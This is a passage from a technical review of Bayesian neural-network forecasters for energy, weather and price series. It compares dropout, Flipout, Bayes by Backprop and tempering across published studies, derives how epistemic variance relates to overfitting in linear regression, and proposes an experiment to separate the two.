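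They warn that large Bayesian networks can be over-regularised, and they multiplied the KL term by a temperature tuned on validation data, which worked best at 0.01. A rough calculation suggests why it had to be so low. There are 20,000 weights between the hidden layers alone. If each had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, together they would add about 37,000 to the KL term. One household had only about five months of data, or some 5,100 half-hourly training readings, so the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 7 per reading to offset that. Forecast errors would have to be more than a thousand times smaller. At a temperature of 0.01, they would only have to be about 7% smaller.

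In six of the eight households, the tempered network had a CRPS 0.8% to 5.2% lower than the same network with ordinary weights, an L2 penalty and early stopping. In the other two, its CRPS was less than 1% higher. The comparison has no run at a temperature of 1, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tempering. It also doesn't show that the epistemic spread was right, and counting each record a hundred times makes that spread about ten times too narrow wherever the data dominate the prior. Brusaferri and colleagues also combined five such networks, and the combination had the lowest CRPS in all eight households, perhaps because separately trained networks restore some of the disagreement that tempering removes.

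A 24-hour forecaster can be tempered unintentionally. If it trains on a window for every hour and its loss sums all 24 outputs, each demand reading enters the data term 24 times, once per horizon. Errors for the same hour are similar at neighbouring horizons, so the 24 terms aren't independent evidence, and the effect resembles a temperature between 0.04 and 1. The right temperature therefore depends on how the software builds the loss as well as on the network and the record. An operator should choose it by CRPS on later validation data, starting from 1, and not copy 0.01 from another forecaster.

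## Whether lower epistemic uncertainty means less overfitting

Forecasters often say that random weights protect a network from overfitting. *Probabilistic Neural Network to Quantify Uncertainty of Wind Power Estimation* (Karami, Kehtarnavaz and Rotea, 2021) estimates a wind turbine's output with Monte Carlo dropout and concludes that the dropout layers made the model "mostly immune to overfitting". *Bayesian LSTM for indoor temperature modeling* (Hannula, Häkkinen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts temperatures in 100 apartment buildings and describes less overfitting as the main benefit of its Bayesian layer. *Bayesian deep learning based method for probabilistic forecast of day-ahead electricity prices* (Brusaferri, Matteucci and colleagues, 2019) credits its method with a "natural regularization effect".

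*Addressing Challenges in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) and *Forecasting Volcanic Radiative Power (VPR) at Fuego Volcano* (2025) mostly credit the prior for reducing overfitting. The volcano forecaster has no variational layers, only a form of weight decay whose strength comes from a Bayesian formula. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that Bayesian networks address the epistemic uncertainty in their weights, which "in turn" makes them more robust against overfitting.

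If epistemic uncertainty causes overfitting, an operator could take a falling epistemic estimate during tuning as a sign that overfitting is falling too. The idea has a reasonable basis, because a network that has memorised a single event, such as a strike or a televised final, may depend on finely balanced weights. Small random changes upset that balance, so forecasts from different weight draws differ, and training with random weights penalises the difference.

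The argument is that dropout and variational layers regularise a forecaster, and that they do so by lowering epistemic uncertainty. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Test error against a plain network

Most of the evidence that these layers regularise compares test errors. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro report these mean squared errors for forecasts one hour ahead:

| Series and network | Plain | Dropout | Flipout | Bayes by Backprop |
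|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, feed-forward | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Pollution, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.15 |
| Air pressure, feed-forward | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Air pressure, LSTM | 0.62 | 0.57 | 2.54 | 2.18 |

Dropout beat the plain network in all four settings. Flipout beat it on pollution but did worse on air pressure. Part of dropout's lead may come from the loss, because the plain network trained on the Gaussian NLL and the others on squared error. Seitzer and colleagues showed that NLL training can leave the mean badly fitted. Training noise is also large. Flipout and Bayes by Backprop share an objective, yet their errors on pollution with the feed-forward network differ by 0.06, almost as much as dropout's gain of 0.07 over the plain network.

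Karami and colleagues found a bigger advantage on four sets of records from a French wind farm, where their dropout network's mean absolute error was 15% to 34% below a plain network's. The dropout network had four layers of 1,024 units and learned its own drop rates. If it did better by limiting overfitting, its lead should shrink as records accumulate. It was 30% and 15% on single seasons, 34% on a full year and 25% on two years. The sets cover different periods, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the plain network had some weakness other than overfitting. Gradient boosting, a method built on decision trees, also beat the plain network on all four sets and came within 0.1% of dropout on the largest.

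The building study points the other way. Hannula and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each building on hourly data from before September 2021, and tested them on the following winter with 10,000 forecasts of 48 hours each. They averaged the typical error over the horizon in three ways:

| Model | All hours equal | More weight on early hours (linear) | More weight on early hours (sigmoid) |
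|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 0.436 | 0.161 | 0.145 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.225 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian LSTM | 0.247 | 0.093 | 0.084 |

The Bayesian version was 6% to 10% worse than the plain LSTM on every average. The paper's list of contributions fairly describes this as "negligible sacrifices in predictive performance", but its conclusion still claims that the Bayesian version generalises better.

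Hannula and colleagues' choice of prior may explain the loss. They tried prior variances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The narrowest prior gave the best forecasts, but they chose 0.001 because the KL divergence settled below 1 for the two wider priors and was 100 times larger for the narrowest. They took a low value to mean that the learned distribution was close to the true posterior. Nobody can compute that distance directly for a network like this, so the value they reported was probably the KL term, which measures distance from the prior. A single weight whose mean lies one and a half prior standard deviations from zero adds more than 1 to that term. If the reported value is a total for the whole layer, the weights had learned almost nothing and mostly added noise, but if it is an average over the weights, they may have learned a good deal.

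Brusaferri and colleagues gave the Bayesian and plain versions of their price forecaster the same layer sizes and tested both on a year of prices. In Italy, both had a root mean squared error of 9.0. In Belgium, the error was 11.3 for the Bayesian version and 11.5 for the plain one. They used a separate network for each hour of the day, and in Italy the Bayesian version had the lower error in 11 hours, the plain version in 11, and the two tied in 2. The researchers attribute differences of this size to chance in training and do not present better accuracy as the main benefit of the Bayesian version.

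*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a Bayesian version of Koopa, a recent forecasting network, on six standard benchmarks. With ordinary ELBO training, its mean squared error was lower than the plain network's on three benchmarks and higher on the other three. Only two of these differences clearly exceeded the variation between runs: a 1.3% lower error on road traffic and a 1.4% higher error on weather. With a different training objective, the same kind of Gaussian weights outperformed the plain network on five of the six.

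The same paper found larger gains on photographs, where ELBO training had a lower error than the plain network in seven of eight comparisons, and dropout did in six. The priors were centred on weights from networks already trained on other images, so they were informative. A forecaster's prior usually only favours small weights.

### Load forecasts and too much regularisation

In *DiffLoad*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on electricity demand, including their own, which adds noise to a recurrent network's hidden state and trains the network to remove it. Dropout's mean absolute error was worse than their method's by 5.5% on a forecasting-competition series, 21% on a series that runs into the pandemic and 8.7% on ten buildings. They suggest that dropout regularised the network too strongly for it to learn useful patterns, and that it makes training and forecasting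 inconsistent.

Their tables allow a more direct comparison with the plain recurrent network. These are the changes in mean absolute error, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Method | Competition series | Pandemic series | Ten buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise head, no random weights | +2.0% | −12.1% | −0.5% |
| Dropout at 25% | −0.1% | +3.9% | −4.4% |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.7% | −16.3% | −0.6% |
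| DiffLoad, Gaussian noise | −1.5% | −9.4% | −3.4% |
| DiffLoad, Cauchy noise | −5.7% | −18.3% | −12.8% |

The heavy tails of the Cauchy distribution reduce the effect of outliers on the forecast. With Gaussian noise, DiffLoad's lead over dropout falls to 1.4% on the competition series and disappears on the buildings. The Cauchy loss therefore explains most of the apparent penalty for too much dropout there.

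The pandemic series fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, since dropout did worse there than no dropout. But they chose the network's size by testing the plain version, then gave dropout a fixed 25% rate. A smaller rate or a wider network might have removed this disadvantage. Bayes by Backprop improved on the plain network everywhere, the best result for variational layers among these studies. On the pandemic series, though, a noise head without random weights achieved about three quarters of that gain.

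### Regularising only the embeddings

The clearest benefit comes from adding random noise to only a small part of the network. Butera and colleagues compared six ways of regularising the embeddings, the short vectors that describe individual series. They tested three architectures on six datasets, covering traffic, air quality, energy use and climate, and trained each combination five times. The table gives the average improvement over unregularised embeddings and the average rank among the six methods.

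| Method | Improvement | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Variational embeddings | 1.21% | 2.0 |
| Periodic resets | 0.95% | 3.0 |
| Dropout | 0.94% | 3.2 |
| Clustering | 0.67% | 4.0 |
| L1 penalty | 0.58% | 4.6 |
| L2 penalty (weight decay) | 0.45% | 3.4 |

The variational version treats the numbers in an embedding like the weights of a variational layer, with a standard normal prior. On the energy-use data, it cut one network's error by 3.7%. Butera and colleagues tuned the layer width and learning rate separately for every variant, so this comparison is fairer than most.

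The gains were much larger on unfamiliar series. In another test, the researchers trained a network on three traffic datasets and applied it to a fourth, fitting only new embeddings. In the most extreme case, the error before any fitting was 57.4 without regularisation, 43.0 with variational embeddings and 34.2 with dropout. After fitting on two weeks of local data, the errors were 25.8, 25.7 and 25.5. On another dataset, both regularised versions ended with slightly higher errors than the unregularised one. Regularisation helped most when data were scarce, as one would expect if it works by limiting overfitting.

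### Why test error is not enough

Test error shows overfitting only when compared with training error. Karami and colleagues, Hannula and colleagues, Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro, and the price study by Brusaferri and colleagues report no training error, and the main results tables in the DiffLoad and Koopa studies give only test errors. Butera and colleagues come closest to showing overfitting because they plot validation error throughout training.

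Without the training errors, we can't tell whether dropout limited overfitting. Suppose the plain pollution network, with a test error of 0.45, had a training error of 0.30, a gap of 0.15. If the dropout network's training error were 0.33, its test error of 0.38 would leave a gap of 0.05, and dropout would have limited overfitting. If its training error were 0.25, the gap would be 0.13, and most of the improvement would come from a better fit to the training data, perhaps because of the different loss.

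A small gap can also be a bad sign, since a forecaster that always predicts the average has almost none.

### Where epistemic uncertainty and overfitting fall together

In linear regression, overfitting is exactly proportional to epistemic variance. For a forecaster with $k$ weights, $n$ independent records and noise variance $\sigma^2$, least squares fits some of the noise, so the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1-k/n)$ on the training data and $\sigma^2(1+k/n)$ on new outcomes for the same inputs. With a flat prior, the epistemic variance averaged over those inputs is $\sigma^2k/n$, exactly half the gap between the two errors.

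The relationship also holds with weight decay, provided that the prior matches the penalty:

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} = \frac{2\sigma^2 k_{\text{eff}}}{n} = 2 \times \text{average epistemic variance},$$

where $k_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of weights, falls below $k$ as the penalty gets stronger. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the penalty multiplies every weight by $h$, then $k_{\text{eff}} = hk$. So anyone who defines overfitting as the gap has a good case that lower epistemic uncertainty means less of it.

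But the operator cares about the test error, which also includes bias. The table applies the formula to a linear demand forecaster with 168 uncorrelated inputs and noise of 1.2 GW. The inputs account for 9 GW² of the variance in demand, and the table's figures are all in GW².

| Records and penalty | Epistemic variance | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, no penalty | 0.34 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
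| One month, weights cut by 5% | 0.32 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| One month, weights cut by half | 0.17 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| One year, no penalty | 0.03 | 1.41 | 1.47 |

Halving the weights also halves the epistemic variance and the gap, but it more than doubles the test error. The narrow prior in the one-weight example did the same kind of damage. Nonlinear networks can fail this way too. Chen and Yu's Bayes by Backprop network, for example, had the lowest epistemic estimate and the worst forecast. Jiménez and colleagues add that the priors that create this bias are largely arbitrary in big networks. They also found that some Bayesian methods gave high epistemic estimates when data were scarce, which they attribute to a failure to learn the curve. High estimates are therefore not reliable either.

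The last row supports a more limited version of the claim. More records lower the epistemic variance, the gap and the test error together, so a shrinking spread is a good sign when the data have grown, nothing else has changed, the network can represent the true relation, and its spread responds to data. Within one trained model, Karami and colleagues found that the epistemic spread was smallest at wind speeds of 5 to 8 metres per second, where records were densest, and fell steadily as the number of records at a given speed rose. Wang and colleagues plotted the spread against the size of the training set and found that DiffLoad's fell, whereas dropout's only fluctuated. The dropout network's fixed 25% rate is a simpler explanation for this than theirs, which was that the network had not learned enough.

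### Where they move apart

With dropout, lower epistemic uncertainty can mean more overfitting. In the linear forecaster, a drop rate $d$ on the inputs multiplies the weights by $1-d$, so the gap between training and test error shrinks in proportion. The epistemic estimate, which is the variance between passes, is about $d(1-d)$ times the variance that the inputs account for, so it grows until $d$ reaches 50%. With one month of records, raising the rate from 0 to 20% cuts the gap from 0.67 to 0.54 GW² and raises the epistemic estimate from 0 to 1.5 GW². An operator who reduced the drop rate to lower the epistemic estimate would get more overfitting.

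Variational layers give another counterexample. Training them without the KL term drives the epistemic estimate towards zero, but it also removes the prior's regularising effect, leaving the ordinary network that the Bayesian layers were meant to improve.

The epistemic spread can also change without retraining. Halving every learned standard deviation in a linear variational forecaster cuts the epistemic variance by three quarters but leaves the average forecast unchanged, so the gap between that forecast's training and test error stays the same. Defenders of the causal claim can answer that random weights reduce overfitting during training, because they raise the loss of forecasters that depend on precise weight values. That is a better argument, but it makes the training noise the cause and the smaller spread a by-product.

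Butera and colleagues' results fit the training-noise explanation. Periodic resets helped as much as dropout, even though a network trained with resets has fixed embeddings when it forecasts and so has no epistemic uncertainty estimate to lower. Resets, dropout and variational embeddings all disturb the embeddings during training. When the researchers disturbed the finished embeddings, for example by adding noise or shuffling them between series, networks trained with any of these three methods lost less accuracy than the others. Lower sensitivity to such changes was associated with better transfer to new series. This is the best evidence in these studies for a link between stable forecasts and generalisation, but the study did not measure epistemic uncertainty.

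Disagreement between draws can improve the forecast, because averaging the draws removes their variance from the squared error. In the earlier five-draw example, if the outcome is 104, the draws have an average squared error of 20.4. The averaged forecast of 100 has a squared error of 16, which is lower by the epistemic variance of 4.4. If two sets of draws have the same average squared error, the set with the higher variance gives the more accurate average. This is one reason deep ensembles forecast well.

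### An experiment to separate the claims

No study described here trains the same forecaster with and without each regulariser while recording training error, test error and epistemic uncertainty. Chen and Yu came close, since they varied the number of records and tracked the epistemic estimate, but their three methods did not include a network with weight decay alone. The missing experiment is not expensive for the small demand network:

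1. Train four versions of the network, with no regulariser, weight decay, dropout and Flipout. All four should have the same layers, noise head and loss.
2. Take four years of hourly data and draw training sets of 13, 52 and 156 weeks at random from them. Random weeks keep the mix of seasons similar at every size.
3. Reserve other whole weeks from the same years for tuning and for a first test. Use the following year for a second test.
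4. Tune each version separately at each size, with 20 runs each. This covers the weight-decay coefficient, the drop rate and Flipout's prior width. The KL term should keep its full weight.
5. Retrain the chosen settings on five different draws of weeks, with three random starting points for each.
6. Record the training error, both test errors and the epistemic estimate.

The error on reserved weeks from the same years, minus the training error, measures overfitting with little drift in demand. The error on the following year also reflects that drift, which dominated Wang and colleagues' pandemic series. Reserving whole weeks avoids the problem with splitting shuffled hours. Hannula and colleagues chose 10% of their records at random for validation, so even an overfitted network could have scored well on them.

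The training error should be computed from the averaged forecast, with the same number of passes as the test error. The loss reported during training includes the variance from the random weights, which makes the training error look too high and the gap between training and test error too small.

The plain and weight-decay networks don't produce their own estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so the 15 retrained networks provide one for all four versions, following the method Jiménez and colleagues used for their reference variance. Comparing this estimate with the spread between passes also shows whether dropout and Flipout produce the right amount of disagreement. Repeating the procedure on a simulated series with a known average would measure the bias as well.

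The tuning takes 240 runs and the retraining takes 180. If each run took as long as in the building study (4 minutes for an ordinary network and 8 for a variational one), the experiment would take about 35 hours on one machine.

Dropout and Flipout regularise the forecaster if they shrink the generalisation gap and lower the error on reserved weeks. They are worth the extra computation only if they also beat tuned weight decay. Testing whether lower epistemic uncertainty is responsible requires comparing settings at a single data size, because adding records lowers both the spread and the gap whatever the cause. The tuning runs already cover many drop rates and prior widths, so they can be used for this comparison. If uncertainty were the cause, settings with a smaller spread would have a smaller gap and a lower error on reserved weeks for both methods.

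Three further experiments would test the cause more directly. Halving Flipout's learned spreads after training changes only the uncertainty. Forecasting with the mean weights, or with dropout off, keeps the effect of noise during training but removes the benefit of averaging. Retraining Flipout without the KL term both lowers the spread and removes the prior. The linear calculations suggest that halving the spreads would barely change the gap and that removing the KL term would widen it.
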